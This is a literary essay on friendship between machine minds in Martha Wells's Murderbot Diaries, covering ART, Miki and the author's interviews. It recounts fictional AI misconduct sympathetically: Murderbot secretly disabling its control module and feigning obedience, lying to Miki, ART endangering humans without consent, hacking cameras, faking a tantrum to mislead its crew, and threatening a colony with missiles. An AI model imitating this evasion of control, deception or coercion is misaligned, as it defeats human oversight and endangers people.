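# Friendship and Kinship Between Machine Minds in Martha Wells's Murderbot Diaries

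## The Murderbot Diaries and their kinds of machine mind

The Murderbot Diaries is a series of science fiction books by the American novelist Martha Wells. Its narrator is a security android, part machine and part cloned human tissue, that has secretly disabled the device its owners use to control it. It calls itself Murderbot, with some irony, and would rather watch television serials than talk to anyone. Companies own most of the thinking machines in its world and hold many people in indentured labour. During the series, Murderbot makes friends without planning to, and several of them are machines. The series has won Hugo and Nebula awards, and Apple TV has adapted it for television.

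Wells had been a novelist for more than twenty years when she began The Murderbot Diaries. In 2020 she told Sarah Wendell, host of the podcast Smart Podcast, Trashy Books, that for about five years before starting the series she had written no human characters, only the shape-shifting people of her fantasy series The Books of the Raksura. She thinks the practice helped. With a nonhuman narrator, she tries to start from its body and experience and to avoid thinking of it as human.

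The series has eight main books so far: *All Systems Red* (2017); *Artificial Condition*, *Rogue Protocol* and *Exit Strategy* (all 2018); *Network Effect* (2020); *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021); *System Collapse* (2023); and *Platform Decay* (2026). They were published in chronological order, except that *Fugitive Telemetry* takes place before *Network Effect*. There are also three short stories.

In *All Systems Red*, the company that owns Murderbot rents it to a survey team under Dr. Mensah, a scientist and leader from the independent society of Preservation. Another company, GrayCris, is murdering survey teams to keep its illegal hunt for alien remnants secret. Murderbot gets Mensah's team out alive and she buys its contract, but it slips away on a cargo ship before she can take it home. Over the next three novellas, it investigates a massacre in its own past, collects evidence against GrayCris,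 and, in *Exit Strategy*, returns to rescue Mensah, whom GrayCris has kidnapped. In *Martha Wells on Platform Decay, Found Families, and What's Next for Murderbot* (Byrd, 2026), Wells said she thought of this return once she had decided that Murderbot would leave. *System Collapse* and *Platform Decay* follow Murderbot's slow recovery from the events of *Network Effect*. In *System Collapse*, it helps keep a company called Barish-Estranza from taking over a colony, and in *Platform Decay*, it brings members of Mensah's family out of an enormous station that rings a mined-out planet.

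Murderbot has its most important dealings with other machines in three of the books. It meets the ship intelligence ART in *Artificial Condition* and the robot Miki in *Rogue Protocol*. In *Network Effect*, a software copy of Murderbot helps Three, a security android it doesn't know, free itself.

### Constructs, bots and ships

Murderbot is a construct, the books' term for a being that combines machine parts with cloned human tissue, including neural tissue. SecUnits such as Murderbot work as guards, ComfortUnits provide sex and company, and CombatUnits fight. All of them are made in factories. Murderbot often passes for an augmented human, a person who was born human and later had technology implanted.

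In Scientific American's 2025 interview *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, Wells explained that Murderbot suffers from anxiety and depression because it relies on human neural tissue, and that ART does not. She also gave a second reason for the difference: ART's makers meant it to work with humans as part of a team, so it never went through most of what Murderbot has been through. Wells does not say how much of Murderbot's fear comes from its tissue and how much from its owners.

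Bots have no human tissue. They range from machines that haul cargo or run a hostel, to bot pilots that fly transports, to heavily armed CombatBots. Miki is a humanoid bot that lives and works with a team of researchers. A bot's appearance can be misleading. In *Fugitive Telemetry*, a harmless-looking dock worker named Balin turns out to be a CombatBot in a false shell, controlled by a mining company.

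The ship intelligences are at the top of the range of machine minds. Murderbot boards ART expecting another simple bot pilot and discovers a mind much more powerful than its own. Machines of the same make can have quite different temperaments. Wells told Wendell in 2026 that Holism, another university ship, is older than ART and a good deal nicer, and that the rivalry between them is almost entirely on ART's side.

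### The governor module

A company controls its constructs through the governor module, a device inside the body that punishes any action the owner has not approved. The combat override module is cruder. It plugs into a port at the back of a SecUnit's neck and gives whoever commands it full control of the unit. In *All Systems Red*, an enemy SecUnit forces one into Murderbot, and Mensah's team removes the module before the takeover is complete. Wendell mentioned to Wells a related moment in which Murderbot kills another SecUnit that carries such a module and briefly wonders whether the mind inside is trapped and knows what is happening.

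Murderbot only partly remembers the events behind its own escape. Before the first book, fifty-seven people died at a mining installation it was guarding, and in *Artificial Condition* it finds out why. One mining group had tried to sabotage another with what Wells described to Wendell as a fairly innocuous trick, but the code was faulty and sent the installation's SecUnits on a killing spree. The unarmed ComfortUnits there died trying to stop them. The company then wiped Murderbot's memory, but a wipe cannot fully erase what the human neural tissue holds, so Murderbot still remembered some of the event.

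Wells called the massacre the last straw after a long build-up. Murderbot got its chance to act when it obtained code it was not supposed to have. Using the code and some research, it worked out how its governor module functioned and switched the module off. It then kept doing its job, pretending to obey, and secretly watched serials.

So disabling the module removes a punishment and puts nothing in its place. Wendell suggested that being trapped by obedience is a theme of the whole series. Wells agreed and added that people can also be trapped by their own fears, which to her describes adolescence. In 2026 she told Wendell that a being controlled all its life has never had to learn which ideas are good, and that this is why Murderbot still has trouble with its impulses.

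### How machines talk

Machines in these books usually talk to each other over the feed rather than aloud. The feed is a wireless network that also carries news, entertainment and work data, and humans reach it through an implant or a device they wear. Machines can include video clips, episodes of serials and working software in their conversations. In *Platform Decay*, a newly freed SecUnit contacts Murderbot, and Wells thinks it may be offering a way to disable a governor module. Murderbot sends it a large bundle of code in return.

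This makes closeness between machines partly a matter of access. Access is dangerous, so a machine that lets another machine in has to trust it a great deal. The sabotage at the mine was software that the SecUnits could not refuse. In *Exit Strategy*, a hostile ship sends attack code into the gunship carrying Mensah's team to safety, to seize its systems and open its airlocks. Murderbot and the gunship's bot pilot fight the intruder together from inside. They corner it in the systems of a docked shuttle and cast the shuttle loose, and Murderbot collapses from the strain.

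### Property, wards and crew

The consequences of such trust depend on where the machines live. In the Corporation Rim, the region of space that companies run, constructs are property. A SecUnit without a working governor module is a rogue, and armed security teams hunt it. Companies also send their SecUnits against each other, so most of the constructs Murderbot meets in *All Systems Red* are trying to destroy it. In her interview with Scientific American, Wells traced the Rim to a tendency she sees today to treat a corporation as more of a person than an individual human.

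Preservation lies outside the Rim and treats bots as citizens. At the end of *All Systems Red*, Murderbot learns that constructs would be citizens too, but notes that they would still need a human guardian. This is one of the reasons it leaves. Wells told Wendell that Mensah began with something of a saviour complex, and that for Murderbot, staying with her at that point would have been "like trading up to a nicer captor". When Murderbot later comes to live on Preservation Station, the head of security is wary of it and makes it promise not to hack private systems. Wells does not regard Preservation as a utopia. She told Scientific American that its people have prejudices but are working on them.

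Preservation's bots still have a life of their own. When Murderbot fights the CombatBot that has been posing as Balin, a crowd of the station's bots, none of them built for combat, arrives to stand with it. The CombatBot sees that it cannot beat a SecUnit and all of them together, and powers down without a human having to subdue it.

The third arrangement is at the University of Mihira and New Tideland, which built ART. Its ships teach, do research and haul cargo in between, and ART is a member of the crew alongside humans. The university raises such minds from infancy in human families. This society comes nearest of the three to equality, but Wells said the upbringing serves the practical purpose of preventing artificial minds that want to kill all humans. A machine's affection for its crew is therefore also a safety measure, so readers may reasonably wonder how freely it was given.

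### A narrator that misreports itself

Nearly everything a reader knows about these minds comes from Murderbot, which is generally reliable about weapons and exits but less so about its own feelings. Wells told Wendell in 2020 that it "can be a very unreliable narrator of itself". It will insist, sometimes more than once, that something did not bother it, and at other times it will make a remark, think it over and give a more honest version. Wells said she tries to plant clues when it does this.

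Murderbot also misreads other people's feelings about it. In *Network Effect*, it decides that Mensah's brother-in-law, Thiago, distrusts it, and it interprets everything he does based on that belief. Wells said Thiago is uneasy at first but less opposed to Murderbot than it believes.

Murderbot tends to deny that it has friendships with other machines. Parrish (2026), in *Apple's Sci-Fi Show About A Killer Robot Who Just Wants To Watch*, describes ART as its best friend, "if it permitted itself to acknowledge the idea of friendship". Many readers agree, and Wells's remarks support them up to a point, but they do not show that every denial hides a friendship. Since Wells says that she leaves clues, a reader who thinks Murderbot cares about another machine should be able to point to one, such as a risk it takes, something it cannot stop thinking about, or a sentence it corrects.

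### Wells on language models

Wells calls minds like Murderbot and ART machine intelligences, but she does not use the term for chatbots. She told Scientific American in 2025 that ChatGPT is not a machine intelligence. In her view, "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for such products, which run on powerful algorithms but have no sentient, individual mind, and a real machine intelligence is probably many years off. She also suspected that fiction had helped AI companies, because decades of likeable robots may have persuaded people that such minds are possible and already exist.

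She returned to the subject in 2026 while discussing with Wendell the television workers whose jobs are at risk from AI. She said that large language models mostly cannot do what their sellers claim, and added a little later, "Fictional AI is great!"

These are two different claims. The first is about sentience, whether there is anyone there to feel or want something. Wells holds it as an opinion and proposes no test for it, and a system could do highly skilled work without feeling anything. The second is about performance, where the evidence changes from month to month, and a passing joke about email doesn't show what current systems can do. Her view does make clear that she means Murderbot and ART to be persons within the stories, not portraits of any product on sale.

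### The television series and the last book

Paul and Chris Weitz created the television series *Murderbot*, with Alexander Skarsgård in the title role. The first season began in May 2025 and adapts *All Systems Red* in ten episodes. The second will introduce ART and Miki. In *The Cast of 'Murderbot' Season 2 Is Ridiculously Stacked*, Eddy (2026) expected the season to adapt only *Artificial Condition*, but Wells told Wendell that it also covers *Rogue Protocol* and *Exit Strategy*, since each novella is too short to fill a season. That leaves *Network Effect*, with Three and the copy of Murderbot, for later.

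It is still unknown who will play the two machines. When Wells spoke to Wendell, the producers were, as far as she knew, still looking for an ART. On 19 August 2026, Apple announced twenty-five new actors for the cast, including Michael Sheen, Tramell Tillman, Wanda Sykes and Steve Buscemi. The announcement, published in The Futon Critic's *Your First Look at the Cast of "Murderbot" Season 2* (2026), does not list their roles. Parrish's suggestion of Sykes, Buscemi or Patton Oswalt for ART's voice was a guess. According to Krajewski's *Hitowy serial science fiction od Apple TV z terminem premiery drugiego sezonu* (2026), Buscemi said in an interview reported on 7 November that he had finished filming and thought the season would arrive the following summer. Apple had not yet given a date.

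Wells told Byrd in May 2026 that she has one more Murderbot story under contract. It will be the last for a while and may be the last altogether, because she feels the character has reached a good place. She would like to set it on Preservation or nearby, if she can find the right idea. Before that she has to finish *Hierarch*, the third novel in the fantasy series that began with *Witch King*.

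## ART and Murderbot: a friendship between unequal machines

Murderbot meets ART because it wants to be alone. At the start of Wells's *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot is travelling to the mining installation where the massacre took place, and it needs a ship with no humans aboard. It picks a cargo transport, but a hauler accident has drawn a crowd to the lock, so it goes to another dock and tries ART, a research vessel making a cargo run without a crew. Murderbot is looking forward to twenty-one cycles, roughly three weeks, of isolation.

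Murderbot could hack the ship but would rather not, because it finds it "creepy" to spend that long with something that doesn't want it there, or that it has tricked into wanting it. Instead, it offers hundreds of hours of serials, books and music in exchange for a ride, and falsely claims to be a free bot on its way home to a human guardian. The ship accepts. Murderbot believes it is dealing with a simple bot pilot, but still gives the ship a choice that Murderbot never got from its own owners.

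The ship, ART, knows it has let a rogue SecUnit aboard and lets Murderbot sense how easily the ship could destroy an intruder. Murderbot complains that nobody warned it about transports "sentient enough to be mean". ART apologises for frightening it, but Murderbot doesn't believe the apology.

ART wants company. The two begin watching serials together, and ART understands the stories better through Murderbot's reactions to them. The stories also affect ART strongly, and at one point Murderbot, whose own mind is far smaller, has to coax ART through its distress over a plot.

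ART then objects to Murderbot's plan to pass as an augmented human, telling it bluntly that it looks and moves like a SecUnit. All SecUnits are built to the same height, so ART offers to shorten Murderbot's arms and legs in the ship's medical suite, and to add hair and other small features that humans notice without realising it. Murderbot has to trust its body to a ship that has already threatened it, but it agrees because it needs to reach the mine and can't see a better way.

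ART stays in contact from orbit while Murderbot investigates. Murderbot has taken a job protecting some young researchers as cover, and when their enemies sabotage the shuttle carrying them, ART takes over the controls through Murderbot's connection and lands it. ART later helps clean up the evidence, and enjoys saying "I told you so". When the two part at the end of the book, Murderbot is upset to leave.

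ART is always the more powerful of the two, and Murderbot couldn't have left the ship in mid-flight if things had gone badly. But ART comes to use its strength differently. It argues, nags and offers help that Murderbot can turn down. Murderbot seems to give less in return, a few hundred hours of television, but ART had no one to watch with. The reviewer jmsudar (2024) finds both machines brilliant but sheltered in different ways, so each understands things the other doesn't.

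### How Wells found ART

ART began as a way to solve a plot problem. Wells told Wendell in 2020 that she usually writes ten to twenty thousand words of a new novella and cuts them to about five thousand before she finds the plot. In her first attempt at *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot needed to look more human, so she gave it a friendly transport with a medical facility and covered the episode in a paragraph of backstory. That paragraph interested her more than the plot she was struggling with, and it felt like a cheat because she was asking readers to believe something she didn't quite believe herself.

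Wells returned to the part of the story set on the station and wrote the search for a ship as a scene. ART came alive as a character as soon as the two machines started talking. In Juniper Books' *Q&A With Martha Wells*, she said that ART was not in the first partial draft and called it "a perfect foil for Murderbot". The two accounts agree if the transport in the earlier paragraph was not yet a character.

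By the time Wells finished the novella, the friendship mattered more to the story than what Murderbot learns about its past. As she started on the next novella, she came to think of ART as "probably the love of Murderbot's life, even though that's not how they see it". She said that Mensah is the most important human to Murderbot, but that it made more sense for its closest relationship to be with a being more like itself.

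ART and Murderbot both live in the feed and can do several things at once, but ART's makers meant it to belong to a team, and it has none of the anxiety that comes with Murderbot's human tissue. Wells told Scientific American that one of the best descriptions of ART she had seen came from someone on the internet, who called it Skynet as "an academic with a family". Skynet is the military computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

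ART has a real family, having grown up as the sibling of a human girl, Iris. The university arranged this as a precaution against building a Skynet. When Wendell suggested that ART was like a superpowered older teenager, Wells replied that its age doesn't really compare with a human's and that it has much more experience than Murderbot.

### ART at home in *Rapport*

Readers had seen ART mostly through Murderbot's eyes until the online magazine Reactor published Wells's novelette *Rapport* in 2025. The story is set soon after *Artificial Condition* and told from Iris's point of view, and Murderbot does not appear in it. ART's crew, who call the ship Peri, are trying to reach an old habitation attached to a corporate station that another company has just seized by force.

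At the start of the story, a visiting scientist asks whether they can approach the station from outside without getting caught. Peri displays an animated plan for breaking the station into pieces, with an estimated 47 percent casualty rate. Tarik, a crew member, accuses Peri of manipulating the scientist into asking. Seth, one of Iris's two fathers, tells Peri that they are not blowing up the station, but the animation keeps running. It stops only when Iris tells Peri privately that it will upset their dads.

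The scene is a joke, and ART claims to be testing whether the visitors can cope with hostile companies, but it is also the best evidence in the series of what ART's upbringing has achieved. ART loves particular people and will stop when they ask. Its concern for strangers on a station is much less certain, and here its family has to restrain it.

Peri has been in a strange mood since its last solo cargo run. On the station it suddenly shows Iris a view of the dock behind her, although it has no drone there. It has hacked the security cameras, which it couldn't do before, and says only that "a source" demonstrated some useful techniques. Later, when a drone follows the team, a floating hauler drifts into the drone's path and knocks it down. Peri admits to arranging this but won't say where it got the code. Iris asks whether the source was another transport. She had thought Peri hadn't found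 any machine on its own level outside the university, and Peri answers that it hasn't found one inside, either.

Peri gives itself away by trying to help. It shows the crew a design for tiny surveillance drones, and Tarik, who once worked as a guard in a contract labour camp, recognises a type he has only known companies to use with SecUnits. He asks where Peri saw them. It answers that no such drones have been aboard, which doesn't answer his question. When he presses, it demands to know whether he is calling it a liar and cuts off his connection.

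Iris thinks that ART, which she calls Peri, is faking its tantrum. It does get furious, but she believes it thinks too fast to misunderstand people or act on impulse, so it must be staging a quarrel to distract them. ART admits this and says it will have to work on its performance. After six seconds of silence, a very long time for such a mind, it says that explaining would mean violating a confidence. Iris guesses that it has met someone who asked it to keep quiet, but the secret is actually ART's own.

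Peri then tells Iris that it had never met another machine intelligence with which it could have "this kind of rapport", and that its new friend has given it a better understanding of trauma. It reveals only afterwards that the friend is a rogue SecUnit. Iris swears aloud in front of the team. She is pleased for Peri but sees the danger, because the university secretly works to keep people out of corporate slavery, and people would die if this work were exposed. She persuades Peri to tell their fathers.

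An earlier scene supports the remark about trauma. Ladsen, one of the visiting scientists, lived through a corporate takeover as a child, and the evictions on the station frighten him. Iris asks ART to be nicer to him. She expects sarcasm, since ART has little sympathy for adults it doesn't know well, but it agrees. Wells doesn't make the connection with Murderbot explicit, but the scene suggests that ART has learned something about trauma from Murderbot, as well as how to break into cameras.

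*Rapport* was a finalist for Best Novelette at the 2026 Hugo Awards but lost to H.H. Pak's "Never Eaten Vegetables", according to the results from the World Science Fiction Convention, LAcon V (2026). An episode of the *Murderbot* television series won the award for short dramatic presentation on the same night.

### Why ART had no such friend before

ART has had possible friends nearby for years. In *Rapport*, Iris knows that it refuses to try to get along with the other machine intelligences in their department, so she doesn't attribute its loneliness to their being unable to keep up with it. Its one-sided rivalry with Holism is consistent with her view. Wells told Wendell that the other ships are probably just curious about what ART has been up to, and she pictures them as eager to share what they know.

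In *Regarding research transports*, the fan writer enemyofperfect (2025) describes having thought ART's quarrel with Holism was personal and being fascinated to learn that it was part of a pattern. They suggest that ART may be neurodivergent by the standards of machines. Other ships think as fast as ART does, so if its mind works differently from theirs, it may always lag behind in their conversations. With humans, or with a SecUnit that has human tissue, it has plenty of time to work out what to say.

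The post presents this as a happy invention that the books allow but don't establish, which is about right. Nothing in *Rapport* shows ART falling behind another ship. Wells has said that writing Murderbot taught her about her own neurodiversity, including that she probably has autism, but she was talking about Murderbot's way of thinking, not ART's.

Iris offers a simpler explanation, which is that ART has always got on better with humans than with machines, so it might well have more in common with someone who is partly both. This complicates Wells's 2020 account, in which Murderbot is drawn to ART because ART is less human than Mensah. If Iris is right, ART is drawn to Murderbot partly because Murderbot is more human than Holism.

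### The abduction

*Network Effect* puts the friendship under strain. Reactor's *Martha Wells Book Club* (2025) describes the novel as a collision between Murderbot's two groups of friends, and ART causes the collision. Murderbot is on a research expedition with Mensah's teenage daughter Amena, Mensah's brother-in-law Thiago, and Arada, Overse and Ratthi, three scientists it knows from Preservation. A hostile transport attacks their ship. Murderbot and Amena end up aboard the transport, which carries them into a wormhole.

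Grey-skinned raiders control the transport, which Murderbot gradually realises is ART. The ship's mind is missing, and Murderbot fears that its friend is dead. Arada and the others have followed, and they board while Murderbot is finishing off the raiders. Murderbot then finds a code phrase that ART left for it and uses the phrase to reload ART's deleted mind.

Murderbot then learns why the raiders came. They had invaded ART and taken its crew. ART had worked out that Murderbot could beat them, so it sent them after Murderbot on the pretext that they could use it as a weapon. ART was right, but the plan put Amena and the others in mortal danger without their consent. Worse, once rescued, ART insists that they all help find its crew.

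Murderbot is furious and stops speaking to everyone. SuperSummary's study guide to *Network Effect* describes how Ratthi and Amena coax it out of a restroom with its mended jacket. When Ratthi calls ART its friend, Murderbot objects that the connection is merely administrative. This is ridiculous after so much grief over ART's apparent death, and it is one of the clearer cases of Murderbot misreporting its own feelings.

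ART has a defence. Raiders were inside its systems, its family was missing, and it had few options left. It also did for its crew roughly what Murderbot does for its own humans whenever it can. And the plan depended on trust, since it would have failed if Murderbot had been weaker than ART believed or unwilling to bring ART back.

Murderbot still has reason to complain. It ran from a company that sent it into danger as equipment, and ART has now offered it to raiders as equipment too. In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot could refuse ART's help. This time it learned of ART's plan only after the plan had worked, and the plan also risked the lives of people who had never met ART. ART may have used Murderbot while trusting it completely.

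### The missiles

They make up by working together. Murderbot joins the search, which leads to a colony where alien remnants have contaminated the settlers. The colonists have split into warring factions, and an alien hive mind seems to control the worst affected. ART's crew get free, but Murderbot is captured while Arada's group is helping them. ART begins firing missiles at the colony and demands Murderbot's return.

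This is very strong evidence of ART's affection. The crew have already escaped, so ART no longer needs Murderbot to find them; it wants its friend back. But many of the people below are victims of the contamination, and ART is willing to let them be harmed for someone it loves, much as it was with Murderbot's humans.

Iris's remark that ART cannot act on impulse makes its threat against the colony worse. A human who fired on a colony for a friend might plead panic, but ART has had time, by its own standards, to consider every alternative. It may have calculated that a frightening enough threat would spare it from doing more. Murderbot escapes with help from another SecUnit and a software copy of itself, so ART never has to show how far it would have gone.

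The university's method of raising ships seems to have worked as intended, in that ART doesn't want to kill all humans. But its loyalty gives it reasons to threaten some of them, and everyone else's safety depends a good deal on whether someone ART loves is there to tell it to stop. Murderbot ends the novel considering whether to join ART and its crew on their next mission.

### Romance, friendship or neither

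Many readers have called the relationship a love story. Wendell told Wells that Hapax, a commenter on her site, had described *Network Effect* as an asexual or aromantic romantic suspense novel. Aromantic people feel little or no romantic attraction, so the phrase is meant to sound contradictory. Wells, who had already seen the comment, said that people who see the relationship that way are "pretty correct" and that she had been thinking along those lines as she wrote.

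Another reader, Malia, pointed to conventions of romance fiction such as two characters forced together, a kidnapping, and enemies who become friends. Wells thought that romance novels had probably influenced her and mentioned Jane Austen and Georgette Heyer. That influence partly explains the plot's structure, but a writer can use the structure of a courtship to tell a story about friendship.

The novelist Anya Johanna DeNiro reads *Artificial Condition* as a story about a difficult friend, and draws on her own experience of meeting other trans women. ART's remark that Murderbot won't pass stung her as much as anything she had read in some time. She writes that advice about passing is nearly unbearable from an outsider, and frustrating in a different way from someone in a similar position, who may be right. She sees the changes made to Murderbot's body in the medical suite as a kind of transition,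 and ART as evidence that prickly friends are sometimes the most reliable.

This reading accounts for more of the novella than the romance reading does, including ART's rudeness and how painful it is when ART is right. Their situations are not quite the same, though, because ART has a home and a family and doesn't have to pass as anything. DeNiro also distinguishes difficult friends from toxic ones. She was writing only about the novella, where ART is plainly difficult rather than toxic. After the abduction, Murderbot has good reason to wonder whether ART is toxic.

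In *Rapport*, a human character assumes the relationship is romantic. Iris asks whether Peri has met someone, and later almost says "fall in love" before changing it to having an understanding. enemyofperfect, who doesn't see the pair as a couple, was briefly irritated, then decided that Iris was using terms from her own life. A commenter on enemyofperfect's post added that people have few models for closeness between bots, let alone between a bot and a construct, so they rely on the kinds of relationships they know.

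Wells said that ART is "probably" the love of Murderbot's life, though neither of them sees it that way. Her remark shows how much ART matters to Murderbot but leaves open what sort of bond they have, romantic or otherwise. She came closer to describing it when Wendell asked what Murderbot would think of *The Untamed*, a Chinese fantasy drama with a very discreet romance at its core. Wells said Murderbot would love the show because it could watch people be very good friends and love each other without having to skip any scenes with bare skin.

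## Miki: a robot that trusts its humans

In *Rogue Protocol* (2018), the novella that follows *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot meets Miki, a human-shaped bot. Miki is much weaker than Murderbot, whereas ART could have crushed Murderbot at any time. Miki belongs to Don Abene, the leader of a research team, and calls her and her colleagues its friends.

Murderbot is on its way to Milu, a planet outside the Corporation Rim, where GrayCris has abandoned a terraforming facility in orbit. Murderbot suspects the terraforming was a cover for mining alien remnants. Proof would help Mensah's case against GrayCris, and might distract the journalists who have started asking where her SecUnit went. Another company, GoodNightLander Independent, now wants the facility and is sending Abene's team to assess it. Murderbot plans to hide on their shuttle, collect the data and leave unnoticed.

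Miki is an obstacle to Murderbot because, as Springer (2018) explains in a review of *Rogue Protocol*, the bot can detect Murderbot both in the team's feed and with its own sensors. So Murderbot contacts Miki and claims to be Rin, a human security consultant whom GoodNightLander has secretly sent to back up the team's two guards, Wilken and Gerth. Miki lets "Rin" see and hear through its own cameras and microphones. In return, it wants Rin to promise to keep its friends safe, and on the shuttle it asks to hear the promise again.

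Murderbot could have hacked Miki instead of lying to it. It hacked the bot pilot of the ship that brought it to Milu and felt only a slight twinge, because it thought the pilot had too little self-awareness to care. SuperSummary's guide to *Rogue Protocol* concludes that Murderbot objects to controlling persons, not to hacking as such. That fits its later takeover of combat drones, which it carries out without a qualm. But lying to Miki is also a way of controlling it, and Murderbot is slower to see anything wrong with that.

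### From contempt to envy

Human-form bots have gone out of fashion in Murderbot's world because specialised bots do most jobs better. Križková's thesis on the series, *The Diary of the Artifically Inteligent Android* (2024), collects Murderbot's first remarks about Miki, which include "just a bare metal bot-body" and "stupid pet robot". Murderbot's opinion worsens as it gets to know Miki, which is relentlessly cheerful and puts emojis in its messages. In a passage that a Goodreads reviewer quotes, Murderbot admits it had thought "pet robot" was an exaggeration, and raises the level of annoyance it expects from 85 percent to 90 or even 95.

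Murderbot next suspects a trap, and it has good reason to doubt any machine that talks about friends. In *All Systems Red* it said that SecUnits can't trust each other even when they work together, whether or not their clients order them to fight for amusement. It needs more contact before it accepts that Miki is hiding nothing. It realises that Miki has "never been abused or lied to or treated with anything but indulgent kindness", and that Miki believes its humans are its friends because they behave like friends. Murderbot tells Miki that it will be out of contact for one minute, and explains to the reader that it "needed to have an emotion in private".

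It doesn't say which emotion, but a scene on the shuttle suggests one. Murderbot watches Miki sit and chat happily with Abene and her colleague Hirune. According to SuperSummary, Murderbot doesn't want to be in Miki's place, yet is angry that no humans ever treated it like that, and can't work out what it does want. This is envy mixed with grief. Murderbot can still find kind humans, as it already has in Mensah, but they can't undo the harm done to it before.

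Murderbot is still contemptuous a little later, when it complains that there must be some happy medium between being treated as "a terrifying murder machine and being infantilized". Abene's team does coddle Miki, but the complaint is also convenient for Murderbot, because if Miki's life is a humiliation then Murderbot hasn't missed anything. Even so, Murderbot sympathizes with Miki. The Kara.Reviews review of *Rogue Protocol* points out that Murderbot has to remind itself that Miki is "just" a bot and doesn't feel pain.

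### Miki's secrets

Miki's honesty is a practical problem for Murderbot. Murderbot considers telling Miki the real purpose of the trip, but Abene would ask how Miki knew, and Miki "wouldn't lie to a direct question," a passage that Switzer (2025) highlights in a review of *Rogue Protocol*. Murderbot therefore keeps up the story about Rin, even though it has just concluded that nobody had ever lied to Miki before.

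The story doesn't last long. Combat bots attack the team inside the facility and carry off Hirune. Murderbot has to come out of hiding to help, and tells the humans that it is a SecUnit working for Consultant Rin. Miki knows this is untrue but says nothing. According to SuperSummary, when Murderbot struggles to thank Miki, Miki makes clear that it cares only that Murderbot rescued Abene.

Miki is shrewder than Murderbot thinks. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, Miki can lie by omission when it wants to, and it realises that Murderbot has the team under surveillance. By this stage Miki also has some evidence for its trust, because it has seen Murderbot keep a promise to protect Miki's friends.

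The greater danger comes from the team's own guards, Wilken and Gerth, whom GrayCris has hired to kill the researchers and destroy the facility. During the search for Hirune, Wilken encourages Murderbot to sacrifice itself to the combat bots. Once she believes the bots have destroyed it, she attacks Abene. Miki defends Abene and loses a hand. Murderbot returns with Hirune and hacks Wilken's powered armour so that she can't move.

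Miki keeps Murderbot's secret at first but later tells Abene the truth. SuperSummary takes this as proof, probably rightly, that Miki puts its human friends ahead of its word. Murderbot had deceived Miki from their first conversation and had predicted that Miki would not lie to Abene, but it still stops speaking to Miki for telling her. Miki criticizes Murderbot for this and is killed soon afterwards, before they can make up. In a reader's review of *Rogue Protocol*, lailybibliography is upset about Miki "dying thinking its first ever bot friend was mad at it".

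### The last order

Murderbot disables Gerth the same way it disabled Wilken, and the team gets away in the shuttle. Abene then agrees to a risky attempt to save the facility, which GoodNightLander has paid for. The attempt leaves the shuttle exposed, and the last combat bot forces its way aboard. As Murderbot fights it, Abene orders Miki to save itself. Miki refuses and joins the fight, and the combat bot crushes the processor that holds Miki's mind. Murderbot destroys the combat bot, and Abene weeps for Miki.

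Readers differ on whom Miki dies to protect. Chan, in a review of *Rogue Protocol*, writes that Miki dies protecting Murderbot, while the Murderbot Wiki's *Rogue Protocol* page describes it as protecting Abene. Križková, citing the page of the novella, writes that Miki gives its life for the humans it considers its friends. Her version is the best supported and matches everything Miki has done up to then. But the accounts differ less than they seem to, because Murderbot was defending Abene's team. Miki could help Murderbot and protect the humans in one act, and it may well have wanted to do both.

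The sources agree that Abene told Miki to look after itself and that Miki refused. SuperSummary treats this as a sudden, unexplained ability and raises the question of how Miki managed it without hacking its governor module. But Miki is a bot, not a construct, and has no governor module to hack, as Daily Kos' *The Language of the Night* points out. McHale's review of *Rogue Protocol* offers a better explanation, that Miki's humans allow it to ignore direct orders, even an order to save itself. Murderbot is overcome by how well they treat Miki. A SecUnit with a working governor module would have had to obey. Because Abene had let Miki have a will of its own, she couldn't make it stay out of the fight.

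### Friend or possession

Miki's humans seem to have been its friends and not just kind owners. Emily Lauer, reviewing *Rogue Protocol* for Women Write About Comics, thinks the events force Murderbot to admit that humans sometimes respect and even love artificial minds. Abene's last order is good evidence for this. Wilken had wanted a machine to die so that humans could get away, but Abene wanted Miki to live, even though she was in danger and Miki might have been able to help. She also does not seem to have kept Miki for its usefulness, if specialised bots could do most of its work better.

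The first objection concerns the source of Miki's affection. SuperSummary argues that Abene may have programmed Miki's personality, and that even if she didn't, years of being treated like a child would have shaped it. In either case, Miki is subordinate to people who made it fond of them. TV Tropes more bluntly lists Miki under "Happiness in Slavery".

Miki's refusal doesn't completely answer this. It shows that Miki was not simply obeying Abene, but a designer could build a robot to put human lives above both its orders and its own survival. Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics rank a robot's duties that way, and one of his robots might have died just as Miki did. But a simple rule about protecting people would not produce everything Miki does. Miki also keeps a secret, judges when to give it up, and objects when a friend goes silent.

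Doubting Miki's affection because somebody else encouraged it would also mean doubting nearly all affection. ART's makers arranged for it to love its family, and human children don't choose the people who raise them. Miki's sheltered life is a more serious problem. Miki has never had to decide whether a human deserves its trust, so its faith in humans in general is less well founded than its faith in Abene, whom it knows well. Its team also included Wilken, who betrayed them.

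Ownership is the strongest objection because it doesn't depend on what anyone feels. Abene can be a true friend to Miki and still have the power to sell it. Miki's good life would last only as long as Abene, or someone equally kind, remained in charge. Abene doesn't seem to see any tension in this. SciFi Bloggers' *Rogue Protocol* review complains that such an obviously lovable robot muddles the series' point about how badly humans treat machines. But Miki makes one part of that point clearer, because Abene owns it and has only ever been good to it. With a SecUnit, it is hard to separate the wrong of owning someone from the wrong of hurting them.

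Wells appears to have said little in public about Miki, and nothing that settles whether she considers it Abene's friend. In Breaking the Glass Slipper's *Five questions with Martha Wells* (2018), which came out a few months before the novella, she said that in general, stories about sentient AI are "basically stories about people", even if the people aren't human. On that view Miki is a person, but this doesn't show that a person can't be friends with their owner, or that Abene has done nothing wrong.

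### Bots among bots

Bots live on different terms in *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021). On Preservation they have human guardians but no owners, and they choose their own jobs and workplaces. Križková notices that a human there refers to a bot as "who". Murderbot investigates a murder on Preservation Station after promising not to hack private systems, and it gets help from Tellus, a free bot at the housing block for visitors. In Switzer's account, Tellus explains that it has the authority to enter unoccupied rooms for maintenance inspections, and the two inspect some rooms and find the victim's. Murderbot deceived Miki to get access to a team's cameras, but Tellus knows what it is helping with and uses its own authority to do it.

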